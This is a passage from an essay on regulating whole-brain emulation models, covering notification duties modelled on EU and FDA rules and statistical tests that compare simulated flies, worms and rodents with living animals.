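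Two of these features would suit brain models. The developer has to disprove the presumption, so it gains nothing by staying silent or offering weak evidence. Alerts from scientists should also work well in a field where most of the experts know one another's projects. The two-week period suits brain models less well because the Act deals with risks to the public, which mostly arise after a model's release, whereas a simulated animal would suffer during the run. A laboratory that ran 100 copies at natural speed for two weeks would accumulate 1,400 animal-days before it had to notify the regulator.

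The other, older scheme, *Directive 2009/41/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009), covers "contained use" of genetically modified micro-organisms, meaning work done behind barriers to protect people and the environment. The laboratory assesses the risk itself and puts the work in one of four classes.

| Class | Risk | What the laboratory must do | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
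| 1 | None or negligible | Notify the authority once about the premises, then keep records | None after the first notice |
| 2 | Low | Notify the authority of the work | None if the premises already have clearance for this class or higher; otherwise 45 days, unless the authority agrees to less or objects |
| 3 and 4 | Moderate and high | Notify the authority and wait for written consent | Up to 45 days for premises that already have clearance, 90 for others |

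The authority checks whether the laboratory chose the right class and can stop the work during the check. If the class is in doubt, the stricter measures apply unless the authority accepts that there is enough evidence to justify milder ones. The laboratory has to report changes that could significantly alter the risk, and the authority carries out inspections.

Nearly all of this would transfer to brain models. The exception is containment, which protects people outside the facility, whereas the possible victim here is the simulation itself. The conditions attached to a higher class would instead have to limit the stimuli, the length of the runs and the number of copies. Registering premises is also less useful for software, because an operator can move a model to rented servers in another country in an afternoon. The first notice should therefore register the operator and include the location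 as a detail.

Three classes of model would probably be enough. For models below every threshold, such as those of single circuits or worms, developers would only need to keep records. They would have to notify the regulator of a model that met any condition on its short list, and get prior consent for one that met all the conditions for requiring a licence. A cautious regulator could require consent for any model of a whole mammalian brain, whatever its fidelity.

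### When the duty should begin

A brain project passes through several moments at which a rule could require a notice.

| Moment | What it catches | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting to map a brain | New maps, years before a model exists | Models built on published maps or on statistical wiring | Low, as few teams map whole brains, though most of them have no plan to simulate one |
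| First run | Everyone who runs a model, including outsiders | Nothing, if operators comply | High without a size limit, because modellers run unfinished versions every day |
| Connecting a body | Models whose outputs change what they sense next | Models that receive pain signals with no body attached | Low, but it sweeps in small worm models |
| Switching on learning | Models that can change after an inspection | Fixed models, however detailed | Low at present, as few large models learn |
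| Releasing the model | Copies about to leave the developer's control | Models that a company keeps private | A delay to open publication |

The first run should be the main trigger, because on any view a model that has never run has felt nothing. It is also the only trigger in the table that would cover someone who downloads a fly connectome and some code at home. The operator should file before the run. To keep the number of filings manageable, the duty should apply only to models on the regulator's short list. An unfinished version would count once it met a condition on the list, even if the team regarded it as a test, because otherwise a developer could avoid filing by calling every version a test.

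Mapping a brain should require only a one-page entry in a register. Cutting up and photographing a dead brain harms no simulated animal, and most people who make connectomes want to study wiring. From these entries, the regulator would learn which species could have a model in a few years. The largest maps depend on public money, so funders could make the entry a condition of the grant.

Adding a body or a learning rule to a simulation, or releasing it, is a better reason to update a notice than to file a first one. The learning rule matters most, because a model that changes with experience drifts away from the version the examiner tested. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that a model cannot form new memories without long-term plasticity. Once the operator switches plasticity on, each copy can acquire a different history, so the regulator needs to know how many copies there are and how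 long each has run. The operator must give notice before a release, because nobody can recall a file once it is on the internet.

The duty to notify should fall on the operator, meaning the person or organisation that decides to run the model. The microbe directive places its duties on a similar party, the "user", defined as any natural or legal person responsible for the work, which includes a hobbyist. Most people who download a model would not bother to prepare a full notice, so someone who runs an unmodified published model with the stimuli already on file could quote the model's register number instead. The team that published the model would have filed the full notice. Where several laboratories each hold one part of a model, the duty has to extend to whoever joins the parts.

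### What the notice should contain

In an annex to the directive, the European Parliament and Council require notices for low-risk microbe work to include the organisms used, the sources of the inserted genetic material and its intended function. A notice for a brain model could follow the same pattern, with datasets and parameters in place of organisms and genes. The table shows what the Berkeley group could have filed for its fly model.

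| Item | What the operator discloses | The Berkeley fly model |
|---|---|---|
| Data sources | Every dataset, its version and the animals it came from | An early release of the FlyWire map; electrical properties from earlier fly recordings and models |
| Measured parameters | Values taken from recordings, and in which species | The cells' electrical properties, the same for every neuron |
| Inferred parameters | Values predicted from something else | Each neuron's transmitter, predicted by software from images |
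| Fitted parameters | Each value adjusted to make the model work, and the data used to adjust it | One, the voltage change that a single synapse causes |
| Omissions | Known features left out, with reasons | Neuromodulation, plasticity, firing without input |
| Planned stimuli | Inputs, strength, duration, number of runs and copies | Activation of taste neurons, and of each of 106 cell types |
| Tests done | All results, including failures | 101 of 106 types predicted correctly; wrong about the Phantom and Usnea cells |

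How much a good result shows depends on which parameters were measured and which were fitted. If a team adjusted a hundred values until the model walked like a mouse, the walk shows only that the adjustment worked. A different set of values might have produced the same walk, a problem that Zanichelli and colleagues call parameter degeneracy. The examiner needs the target data for each fit to test the model on something it was not fitted to.

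The microbe notice has no real counterpart to planned stimuli, which may be the most important item for a rule about suffering. A model that receives sugar signals for ten seconds raises less concern than the same model receiving signals from the neurons that detect burning heat. The amount of stimulation matters too. An operator that plans 1,000 one-minute runs on each of 50 copies will run 50,000 minutes, or about 35 days, of simulated time. The operator should report that total at the start and again when the work ends, and should explain how it would stop a run early.

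The notice also needs to state the simulation's time step and numerical precision. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, explain that a program advances a model in small time steps, and that steps that are too large can make neurons fire together when they should not. Precision is the number of bits used to store each number. Scientific software commonly uses 64, and some brain models use 8 or fewer. Either setting can degrade a faithful model without changing its wiring or equations, so an examiner should know both before reading any test result.

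### The incentive to understate fidelity

Regulators already judge whether a simulation resembles the thing it represents. Manufacturers seeking approval for a medical device from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may support their application with a computer model, for example of blood flowing through an artificial valve. The FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023) recommends a framework in which the evidence needed depends on the risk of relying on the model. The framework draws on the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) standard V&V 40.

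V&V stands for verification, which checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation, which checks that the equations describe the real object. Under the standard, a manufacturer first states the question the model will help answer and the model's exact role, called its context of use. The evidence required depends on how heavily the decision relies on the model and how much harm a wrong decision could do. A regulator of brain models could itself set the context of use as "deciding whether this model has reached the mouse threshold", and require more evidence for the mouse threshold than for the fly threshold.

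The framework suits connectome-based models fairly well. According to MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Publishes Final Guidance on Assessing Credibility of CM&S in Device Submissions*, it applies to models based on physics or mechanisms and excludes standalone machine-learning models, so a network trained only to reproduce recordings of brain activity would fall outside it. Such models are a distant prospect for most animals. Zanichelli and colleagues report that even for the worm, a highly predictive one would require almost ten times as many recordings as now exist.

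Applicants' incentives do not carry over. A device manufacturer wants the FDA to believe its model, so it gathers favourable evidence and the FDA looks for exaggeration. A developer facing a limit on faithful brain models wants the regulator to find that its model is not faithful. In a commentary on the 2021 draft of the guidance, Lenz (2022) quotes the FDA's complaint that submissions "often lack a clear rationale" for believing their models. Such a gap weakens a device application, but under a fidelity limit it would help the developer unless the rule counted missing evidence against the developer.

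A developer can make a good model look poor by running the tests with a coarse time step, choosing the behaviours the model handles worst, leaving a good dataset out of the fit, or doing no tests at all. Making a poor model look good is much harder, at least on tests the developer has not seen. An examiner can therefore trust a high score even from a reluctant developer, but should treat a low one as close to no evidence until somebody else has run the model. Suppose that half the models an examiner sees are above the threshold, and that an honestly run test passes 90% of those and wrongly passes 5% of the rest. A model that fails then has about a 10% chance of being above the threshold. If developers sabotage the models above the threshold so that only 30% of them pass, that chance rises to 42%. A model that passes is still above the threshold 86% of the time, compared with 95% when everyone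 is honest.

Academic groups gain prestige from fidelity and companies have to impress investors, so a developer may well tell the press that it has copied an animal's brain but describe the model to the regulator as a crude sketch. The notice should include every claim the developer has made about the model's fidelity in public, in grant applications and to investors, and the developer should have to explain any difference between those claims and what it tells the regulator.

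The strongest remedy is an independent run, in which the operator hands over a working copy and the examiner runs it on other machines with finer settings. This takes little computing power for an insect-sized model, and a simple mouse model would need only a small cluster. Linssen and Koene suggest comparing a model with variants that use different time steps and numerical precision to check whether the designers' choices were adequate. The same comparison would expose deliberate degradation, because fidelity would jump when the examiner restored the finer settings. The test may itself cause the suffering that the rule is meant to prevent, so the examiner should begin with harmless inputs and short runs.

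If a developer knows the test in advance, it can adjust the model to fail that test and little else. Linssen and Koene want a standard minimum set of tests for brain emulations. Publishing such a standard would help science, but a regulator should keep some items secret and replace them regularly. Linssen and Koene note that designers of psychological tests can detect people who are "faking good or bad", for example by looking for inconsistent answers. A model that recognises sugar at low and high concentrations but not in between would be similarly suspect. Secret tests need fresh recordings from living animals, which few laboratories can make. A funder could hold back a tenth of the recordings from each project it supports and give them to the examiner.

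Access to code should include the version history and the logs of past runs. A history showing that someone coarsened the time step a week before the inspection is better evidence than a test score. Companies will worry about trade secrets. The microbe directive lets a laboratory request confidentiality if it justifies the request, but some facts always stay public, including the laboratory's name, the location, the class of work and the assessment of foreseeable effects. The same list of public facts would suit brain models.

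Penalties for omission must exceed what a developer could gain from delay or from avoiding a licence. But a team that begins to suspect its model can suffer may keep quiet if it could be punished for reporting the suspicion, and nobody would then help the model. A regulator could punish concealment heavily while giving immunity to teams that report late but voluntarily. It could also copy the directive's rule on doubt and treat any feature that a developer has not tested, or will not let the examiner test, as present. This would remove most of the benefit of leaving parts of a notification blank, at no expense to the regulator.

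Companies may one day have a reason to seek high fidelity scores for human emulations. Linssen and Koene imagine laws that guarantee an uploaded person a minimum fidelity, since a crude copy might leave that person impaired. A company subject to both such a law and a notification threshold would want low scores for its animal models and high scores for its human ones, so the examiner would need tests that resist manipulation in both directions.

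### Registers, licences and the burden on harmless research

Several writers on artificial sentience have proposed duties of this kind, mostly without brain models in mind. In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), the philosopher Jonathan Birch proposes licences for companies that try to create artificial systems that might be sentient, or whose work risks doing so unintentionally. To get a licence, a company would have to sign up to a code of good practice that includes transparency. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025), by Patrick Butlin and Theodoros Lappas, offers voluntary principles for research organisations. It recommends moving in phases towards systems more likely to be conscious, considering advice from outside experts, and sharing findings with the public and the authorities, except where this would help irresponsible people create conscious systems that they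 might mistreat. That exception is hard to reconcile with neuroscience, where publishing the whole connectome is normal and has made most of the fly research possible.

The Carboncopies Foundation's *Ethics Framework*, written specifically for brain emulation, includes safety review, transparency and accountability among its themes. A notification duty could serve these aims. The foundation calls the framework a living document open to public comment.

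Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, reports that the philosopher Thomas Metzinger wants a ban on research into artificial consciousness, while John Basl favours milder safeguards. Chomanski attributes the problem more to institutions than to the morals of individual researchers. An emulation depends entirely on whoever controls its software, and whether that is acceptable depends on what stops the controller from abusing that power. He expects competing institutions to protect emulations better than a single central one. For notification, that might mean several registers, kept by funders, universities and professional bodies. Developers have an incentive to understate fidelity and would choose the most lenient register, which is a strong argument against letting them choose. Competition might still work if the registers shared one set of thresholds, or if an outside body assigned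 each project to a reviewer.

A register is practical because the field is small enough that a few officials could know every major project. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 including neighbouring areas, though they warn that the numbers are hard to establish.

The field's small size is also the best reason to worry about the burden. Zanichelli and colleagues write that the presence or absence of each contributor can shape the field's direction, so losing a few people to paperwork would be a real loss. Suppose that a notice takes one person two weeks to prepare and that operators file 200 a year. That is 400 weeks of work, or nearly nine people working full time, a little under 2% of a field of 500. This seems tolerable if the duty covers only models on the short list. But most models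 that neuroscientists run are small circuits that nobody thinks can suffer. If the duty covered those too, it would fall mainly on the thousands of people in neighbouring areas, most of whom build nothing close to a threshold. The directive's light treatment of low-risk work also helps. Its lowest class requires only records, and in the next class a laboratory may start after 45 days if the authority has not objected, so a slow official cannot hold up a project indefinitely.

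Outsiders are the hardest people for any register to cover. The estimate of 500 leaves out students and small companies that download a published connectome, and they may never have heard of the duty to notify. Sites that host connectomes could ask users to register and declare any plan to run a model. This would achieve little for the fly, because its connectome has already been widely copied. No complete mouse connectome exists yet, so funders can still make this a condition of access before the first release.

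## Comparing the simulation's behaviour with the living animal's

An examiner with a working copy of a model can run it and compare its behaviour with that of living animals. A fair test has to measure how much the model differs from the animals, and whether that difference is larger than the differences among the animals themselves. Just watching the model is weak evidence, because most people will accept an animated insect as a fly if it walks up to some food and rubs its legs together. Linssen and Koene would compare a model with either one original individual or a typical brain, and a species threshold requires only a match with a typical animal.

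### From a list of behaviours to a measured distance

The examiner starts with an ethogram, a catalogue of what members of the species do. No ethogram is complete, so the examiner should settle the list of behaviours before seeing the model run, sort them into the four kinds below, and draw tests at random from each.

| Kind of behaviour | Example for a fly | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Innate | Jumping away from a fast-approaching shadow | Circuits that need no experience |
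| Learned | Avoiding a smell that came with a shock | Plasticity |
| State-dependent | Drinking water when thirsty and ignoring it otherwise | Neuromodulation |
| Novel | Crossing a cluttered arena that the builders never used | Whether the model copes with what nobody fitted it to |

Learned behaviour is easy to misjudge. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) describes a fly model of 172,433 spiking neurons from the brain and nerve cord of one female, which used the Berkeley model's published parameters and was connected to a simulated body. The researchers trained it by pairing an odour with a reinforcement signal that weakened certain synapses in the mushroom body. Before training, all 20 simulated flies walked to the source of the odour, and afterwards none did. But none did after reinforcement without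 the odour either. About two-thirds of the neurons that should encode the smell were firing when there was no smell, so the model learned the same thing in both cases, and an examiner who saw only the paired training would have wrongly passed it. The model's learning depended on the pairing only after the researchers cut one class of synapse to 15% of its strength.

The model failed more clearly on state-dependent behaviour. A thirsty fly extends its proboscis in response to water, but in the model, water alone left the proboscis motor neuron silent. The model omits neuromodulation, so it cannot represent thirst.

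Next the examiner films reference animals, ideally of the strain, sex and age that supplied the model's data, in an arena that the simulation can copy. Software locates the joints in footage from several cameras and reconstructs the animal's three-dimensional posture at each moment. The simulated body's joint positions are known exactly, so the examiner should add the tracking software's usual errors to them, or film the simulated body with virtual cameras and process that footage in the same way.

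The examiner then reduces each individual's recording to $K$ features, such as walking speed, stride length, the share of time spent grooming, and how often one behaviour follows another. One simple distance between individuals $a$ and $b$ is

$$d(a,b) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\frac{x_{ak}-x_{bk}}{s_k}\right)^2}$$

where $x_{ak}$ is the value of feature $k$ for individual $a$ and $s_k$ is the standard deviation of that feature across everyone compared. Dividing by $s_k$ makes a difference count for more when individuals rarely differ by that much.

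To get the animal-to-animal baseline, the examiner puts the model in a pool with $n$ reference animals and calculates each member's average distance from all the others:

$$D_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j \ne i} d(i,j)$$

The animals' values of $D_i$ are the baseline for judging the model's value. If the model were just another animal, its value would have a $1/(n+1)$ chance of being the most extreme, where $n$ is the number of animals. With 19 animals that chance is 5%, the customary threshold for statistical significance. With ten it is 9%, so even a wildly unrealistic model could not fail the test at the 5% level.

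The sample size has to be the number of individuals. Minnick and colleagues refer to 20 flies, but each was the same connectome with different random input and a different start. Twenty runs of one simulated fly show how reliably that fly does something, but not how much simulated flies would differ from one another.

### Training a program to tell real from simulated

A distance built from chosen features misses whatever the examiner did not think to measure. The classifier test avoids this by letting a program find the differences. The examiner gives the program recordings labelled "real" or "simulated", trains it to predict the label, and then tests it on recordings it has not seen, half of each kind, so that guessing would be right 50% of the time. The best possible classifier would reach an accuracy of

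$$a^* = \tfrac{1}{2}(1+T)$$

where $T$ measures how little the two sets of recordings overlap, from 0 when they have the same distribution to 1 when no recording could belong to both. Any actual classifier does at most this well, so its accuracy $a$ gives a minimum, $T \ge 2a-1$.

This test also needs a baseline, because two groups of real animals differ slightly when they are filmed on different days or at different temperatures, or come from different broods. The examiner trains the same kind of program to separate two such groups and compares its accuracy with the first program's.

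Suppose a classifier separates two groups of real flies 58% of the time and simulated from real flies 93% of the time. Then $T$ is at least 0.16 for the first comparison and 0.86 for the second. With 200 independent test recordings in each comparison, the 95% margins of error are about 7 points for the first accuracy and 4 for the second. Chance cannot explain the 35-point gap, so the model fails. If the second accuracy had been 61%, the examiner could not have distinguished the simulated flies from another group of real ones.

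A classifier may be able to tell simulated recordings from real ones only because the simulated ones lack the jitter of a real camera. A developer who wants to stay below a threshold could also make the simulation fail deliberately, by adding a tremor to each step that is too small for viewers to notice but easy for a classifier to detect. When a simulation fails, the examiner should identify the features the classifier used, remove any unrelated to the brain model, and retrain it.

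Whether a simulation passes depends on the classifier. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, a 2026 paper on software agents that exchange messages, states formally that one system is indistinguishable from another only to a particular judge. A weak classifier trained on a few minutes of film will score near 50% on almost any simulation. A rule should therefore specify the classifier and the amount of training data, or require several classifiers and use the result from the most accurate one.

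People are no more reliable as judges. In *BEAGLE* (2026), a study of software that imitates students at work, 71 people classified 852 recordings, half of them simulated, and tended to call both kinds real.

### Showing that two things match

When a test finds no significant difference between model and animal, the model may be good or the recordings may be too few. Equivalence testing separates these cases by requiring positive evidence of a match. *BEAGLE* used the standard version, called two one-sided tests. The examiner first sets a margin $\Delta$, the largest difference that would not matter, and then checks that the measured difference $\hat{\delta}$, with standard error $SE$, is reliably above $-\Delta$ and reliably below $+\Delta$:

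$$\frac{\hat{\delta}+\Delta}{SE} > t \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\Delta-\hat{\delta}}{SE} > t$$

Here $t$ is about 1.7 for a 5% error rate and a few dozen recordings. Both conditions hold exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin.

The regulator can set the margin, $\Delta$, from the variation between real animals. For example, real flies might walk at 12 mm per second on average, with a standard deviation of 2 between individuals, and the regulator might use that 2 as $\Delta$. The simulated fly averages 12.8. If the standard error is 0.5, the confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.05 to 1.65, which is within the margin, so the speeds match. If sparse recordings leave a standard error of 1.0, the interval runs from −0.9 to 2.5. It then includes zero but extends past the margin, so the examiner has shown neither a match nor a difference.

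The regulator can treat an interval wholly inside the margin as a match and one wholly outside it as a failure to match. An interval that is only partly inside leaves the result undecided, which would suit a developer who hopes to stay below a threshold. The regulator can therefore treat it as a match if the developer could have supplied more data and didn't.

### How much a run of passes proves

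Suppose a model passes all 20 of 20 behaviours drawn at random from the list. If it would fail a fraction $f$ of the whole list, its chance of passing all 20 is $(1-f)^{20}$. The largest $f$ that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence solves

$$(1-f)^{20} = 0.05, \qquad f = 1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.14$$

At 95% confidence, a perfect score on the 20 tests is still compatible with the model failing up to about 14% of the behaviours on the list. Lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 straight passes, and lowering it to 1% takes 299. The evidence for each kind of behaviour is weaker. If the 20 tests were five of each kind, passing all five tests of learned behaviour would be compatible with failing up to 45% of the learned behaviours on the list. None of these figures covers behaviours that the list leaves out.

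Requiring a model to pass all 20 tests would also compound the examiner's mistakes, as an "all conditions" rule does. If each test independently had a 5% chance of wrongly failing a living fly, the fly would pass all 20 only 36% of the time. Allowing three failures raises that to 98%, but a model that fails three of 20 may fail as many as 34% of all the listed behaviours. A good way to set the allowance is to score some reference animals, held back from the baseline, on all 20 tests.

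### The embodied Turing test and the closest attempts

Twenty-seven neuroscientists and AI researchers proposed a general version of this comparison, the embodied Turing test, in *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2022). In Alan Turing's original test, a machine passes if a judge cannot tell its conversation from a person's. An artificial animal, robotic or simulated, passes the embodied test if its behaviour is indistinguishable from that of its living counterpart. Each species has its own test, so an artificial beaver would have to build a dam. The researchers proposed working upwards from worms through flies, fish and rodents to primates, using existing behavioural recordings as benchmarks, and having funders and large institutes standardise the tests. They thought that no system at the time was close to passing.

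The test's proposers wanted to improve AI, so they did not care what was inside the artificial animal. A regulator does care, because a program could in principle pass the test without resembling a brain. The most advanced attempts come from both traditions, and the two have few strengths in common.

BAAIWorm, the roundworm model with 136 neurons, is built in detail. *A Biophysically Detailed C. elegans Circuit as a Task-Agnostic Dynamical Core* (2026) lists 15 sensory neurons, 80 motor neurons and 41 interneurons, with realistic shapes, 14 families of ion channels, 1,115 chemical synapses and 786 direct electrical junctions. The model also includes feedback from the body and surroundings, which earlier worm simulations mostly lacked. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) nonetheless classes it as a model of one behavioural regime, not a digital twin of the whole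 worm. It can only crawl, so it could seldom attempt a behaviour that an examiner picked at random.

Work on larval zebrafish covers single responses. Zanichelli and colleagues mention embodied models that reproduce the optomotor response, in which a fish swims along with a moving pattern and so holds its place in a current. A simulation that used measured wiring predicted the activity of the circuit that holds the eyes steady. An examiner could test each against real fish, but each covers only a small part of a larva's behaviour.

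The "virtual rodent" in *A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviours* (Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues, 2024) goes furthest in reproducing movement, but uses none of a rat brain's wiring. The team filmed freely moving rats, reconstructed their postures in three dimensions, and trained an artificial neural network to make a simulated rat body repeat the movements. The training used reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for better results. The trained network works out which forces will produce a desired movement.

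The researchers also compared the network's activity with recordings from the motor cortex and striatum, two brain areas involved in movement. According to *Embodied sensorimotor control*, a review of such models, the network's activity fitted the recordings better than the alternatives did. In 2025 Aldarondo and colleagues issued a correction after finding that a software bug had dropped some spikes. The number of recorded neurons rose from 1,249 to 2,654 in the striatum and from 843 to 1,177 in the cortex, and they reported that their conclusions stood.

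On the 2025 checklist for brain emulations, the virtual rodent would score at or near the bottom for wiring and for neuron detail. It also copies movements the team gives it and does not choose what to do next. A classifier might have difficulty distinguishing it from a rat in two-second clips but would probably succeed with an hour of free behaviour, which is a reason to include long recordings in any test.

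One fly controller falls between the two traditions. In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) arranged an artificial network according to the fly connectome and trained it to walk and fly in a simulated body, first by imitating an existing controller and then by reinforcement learning. They trained three other networks the same way for comparison. The table gives the average error in body direction, in degrees.

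| Network | Slow, straight walking | Fast, sharp turning |
|---|---|---|
| Fly connectome | 5.0 | 8.3 |
| Shuffled connectome | 7.8 | 13.6 |
| Ordinary network with no fly wiring | 6.8 | 13.9 |
| Random network | 12.1 | 125.4 |

The connectome gave the best results, but an ordinary network came within two degrees of it on a straight line. Training can also hide biological mistakes. Jin and colleagues treated the neurotransmitter glutamate as excitatory, whereas Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?*, treated it as inhibitory, as earlier whole-brain fly models had. At least one of these choices must be wrong for many synapses. The simulated fly still walked well, and the connectome beat the other networks even when the researchers removed the synapse weights.

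### How a body misleads in both directions

A brain model reaches its surroundings through a body model and an interface, the rules that turn neural activity into movement and sensation into neural activity. A body model with built-in routines for balancing and stepping can turn almost any signal into a plausible walk. In the March 2026 "upload", the brain model switched such routines on and off, and Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that a random generator or another animal's brain could have produced much the same film. An interface with trained parts can compensate for an inaccurate brain model at least as easily. Guan and colleagues note that a roundworm's connectome can drive realistic walking in a simulated fly when the interface learns. BAAIWorm's circuit has even steered a robot arm, but its synapses were held fixed and all the learning took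 place in the layers that feed it camera images and read out its motor neurons, so the result doesn't show that roundworms can control a robot arm.

A crude body can instead make a working brain simulation look faulty. Minnick and colleagues tested many of the same neurons in their model with and without the body. One class of neuron makes a fly groom with its front legs. Without the body, activating these cells made the motor neurons of the front legs fire at 24.6 spikes per second and left those of the other legs almost silent, as it should. With the body, the simulated fly walked faster, because the interface converts any leg activity into forward stepping. For the same reason, the body could not show whether the neurons that make a real fly walk backwards would have done so in the simulation. An examiner who had only the film would mark both as failures of the brain.

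A body that makes the brain simulation seem closer to the animal than it is leads to false alarms, and a crude body leads examiners to miss simulations that have crossed the threshold. A developer who wants to avoid a licence has a reason to submit a crude body, so the examiner should choose the body, or at least repeat the tests with a second one that the developer did not build.

### Swapping out the brain

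To find out how much of the behaviour comes from the brain model, the examiner replaces the model while keeping the body, surroundings and interface the same. Three replacements are easy to make: a short script of a few rules, random signals with the same average activity, and the same network with its connections shuffled. If a replacement produces the same behaviour, that behaviour is not evidence about the brain model. Each replacement should get as much tuning as the original, or a poor result may only reflect the lack of tuning.

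Minnick and colleagues did most of this in their main experiment, in which simulated flies had to find 32 odour sources spread over nine walled arenas.

| What controlled the fly | Sources reached, of 32 |
|---|---|
| Measured wiring | 30.25 (95%) |
| Shuffled wiring | 5.80 (18%) |
| Measured wiring without the mushroom body | 3.45 (11%) |
| Random walk at the fly's speed | 2.20 (7%) |
| Script that knows where the sources are | 29 to 32 (91–100%) |

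The shuffle kept the number and sign of every neuron's connections and changed only the partners, so the drop from 95% to 18% is good evidence that the specific wiring matters. The team also recorded the motor commands from successful runs and replayed them with the fly's senses disconnected and its starting direction turned by 30 degrees. Flies running these replays reached 2% of an arena's sources, against 94% for flies that could still smell and see, so the behaviour was not a fixed routine.

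A further experiment limits what these results show. The interface calculates which way to turn from the difference in odour between left and right, and the brain model supplies only a number, the valence, that sets how strongly the fly approaches or avoids. In a smaller arena with three sources, flies without a mushroom body reached none of them. When the researchers fixed the valence at 1.44, close to its normal value, those flies reached all three in every run, and the average for flies with shuffled wiring rose from 0.10 sources to 2.55. This constant replaced the output of 4,608 neurons. Minnick and colleagues acknowledge that the connectome supplies the valence and that they have not shown that it computes the turn.

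The task is also too easy, because a simulated fly could score 95% or better by reaching every source along paths that no real fly would take. The Carboncopies Foundation distinguishes performance of a task from correspondence with the animal, and a species threshold concerns only correspondence. An examiner would use the same runs to compare the simulated fly's paths, pauses and turns with those of living flies in a copy of the arena.

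The verdict can depend on how the examiner shuffles the wiring. In *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison* (2026), networks with randomised wiring evolved to do better than a compressed fly connectome. The paper's explanation is that randomising the links between sensory and motor neurons helps in a task where a short, reactive route is useful. Shuffling can thus give a network an advantage that the fly never had. Guan and colleagues guarded against a related problem by using six kinds of shuffle that kept progressively more of the real structure, from only the number of connections up to the links between developmental groups of neurons in each leg.

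They simulated the leg circuits in two male nerve cords, without a body, and measured two features of walking. The first was rhythm. Many shuffled networks were more rhythmic than the real ones, so a regulator who accepted a walking rhythm as a sign of faithful wiring would be fooled easily. The other was coordination, meaning that muscles which extend a joint take turns with those that bend it. The score was

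$$S = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{p=1}^{20} G_p\left[-\rho(e_p, f_p)\right]$$

where $\rho(e_p, f_p)$ is the correlation between the two muscle groups' signals in pair $p$, and $G_p$ is 1 if both signals vary enough to count and 0 otherwise. Perfect alternation in every pair would score 1. One real nerve cord scored 0.31, against at most 0.15 for any of its 40 shuffled versions, and the other scored 0.17 against at most 0.08 for 30. When the researchers redirected inputs from one muscle group to its opponent, the score fell below zero, though each motor neuron still received nearly the same amount of input.

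An examiner can use this method to choose what to measure. Before testing a developer's model, the examiner runs shuffled versions of it on each candidate behaviour and drops any that these versions reproduce. Guan and colleagues wrote down their criteria before seeing the results, and a regulator should do the same, because with enough measures to choose from, someone can always find one that the model passes or one that it fails.

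### When the model has no body

Many brain models have no body, so there is no behaviour to film and compare with the animal's. As with any untested feature, this missing evidence should not count in the developer's favour. The examiner can recover part of it in two ways.

One way to compare the simulation with the animal is to read the simulated motor neurons directly, as the Berkeley group did with the neuron that lifts the fly's proboscis. Minnick and colleagues extended the approach to 15 pathways with known effects on behaviour, and set the criterion for each before running it. A pathway passed only if it had the right effect and the effect disappeared when they shuffled the wiring. Seven passed outright, including sugar detection, one of the escape triggers and the grooming command. Others passed only under special conditions. For example, the giant fibre, a neuron that launches a fly's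 escape jump, did not activate the jump muscle's motor neuron until the researchers added a connection to represent an electrical junction that the connectome does not record. These checks are easy to run and hard to fake, but they cover single reactions and don't test how an animal organises its behaviour over an hour.

The other option is to connect the model to a standard body through a fixed interface that is the same for every developer and has no trained parts. Two detailed fly bodies already exist, and several groups have built whole-body mouse models. The examiner should still start with short, harmless runs and use the brain-swapping controls, since a standard body can be as misleading as any other. If no suitable body exists for the species, the record should state that nobody has tested the behaviour, and the decision has to rest on how the team built the model and what its neurons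 do.

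## Comparing activity inside the simulation with activity in the animal's brain

A simulated animal can behave like a living one even if nothing inside it resembles a brain. For example, a simulation could reproduce a simple behavior of larval zebrafish this way. When an experimenter holds a larva's head still and shows it stripes that drift as if a current were carrying it backwards, the larva swims to hold its place. Its swimming has no effect on the stripes, so after a while it gives up, rests, and later tries again. In the living larva, both neurons and astrocytes (a type of glial cell) take part in this behavior, and there are about 130,000 of each.

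Keller, Tornell and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Behavior and Whole-Brain Dynamics Emerge in Embodied Zebrafish Agents*, used a controller that switches in the same way and has no cells at all. It keeps two running totals:

$$\frac{dF}{dt} = -\lambda_F F + k_F\, e(t), \qquad \frac{dG}{dt} = -\lambda_G G + k_G \max(0,\; F-\theta_F)$$

Here $e(t)$ is the effort the fish is wasting, $F$ is its accumulated futility, and $G$ is an inhibitory signal that builds up once $F$ passes the threshold $\theta_F$. The constants set how fast each total grows and leaks away. When $G$ passes its own threshold, the controller stops the swimming. Resting wastes no effort, so both totals shrink and swimming resumes. If the controller has suitable constants, an examiner who only timed the bouts of swimming could mistake it for a fish.

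### Why a wiring diagram does not settle the activity

A developer might say that its model contains the animal's connectome, so its activity must be right. A circuit of two neurons shows why this doesn't follow. Neuron A receives a stimulus of strength $I$ and drives neuron B, and B inhibits A. Each neuron multiplies its net input by a gain, $g_A$ or $g_B$, that a connectome doesn't show. Their activities settle at

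$$a = g_A(I-b), \qquad b = g_B\,a, \qquad \text{so} \qquad a = \frac{g_A I}{1+g_A g_B}$$

If both gains are 1, then $a$ and $b$ are both $0.5I$. If $g_A$ is 2 and $g_B$ is 1.5, $a$ is still $0.5I$ but $b$ is $0.75I$. Someone who recorded only A, which might be the neuron that moves a muscle, would see no difference at any stimulus strength. A single recording from B would reveal the difference, because $a$ and $b$ together determine both gains.

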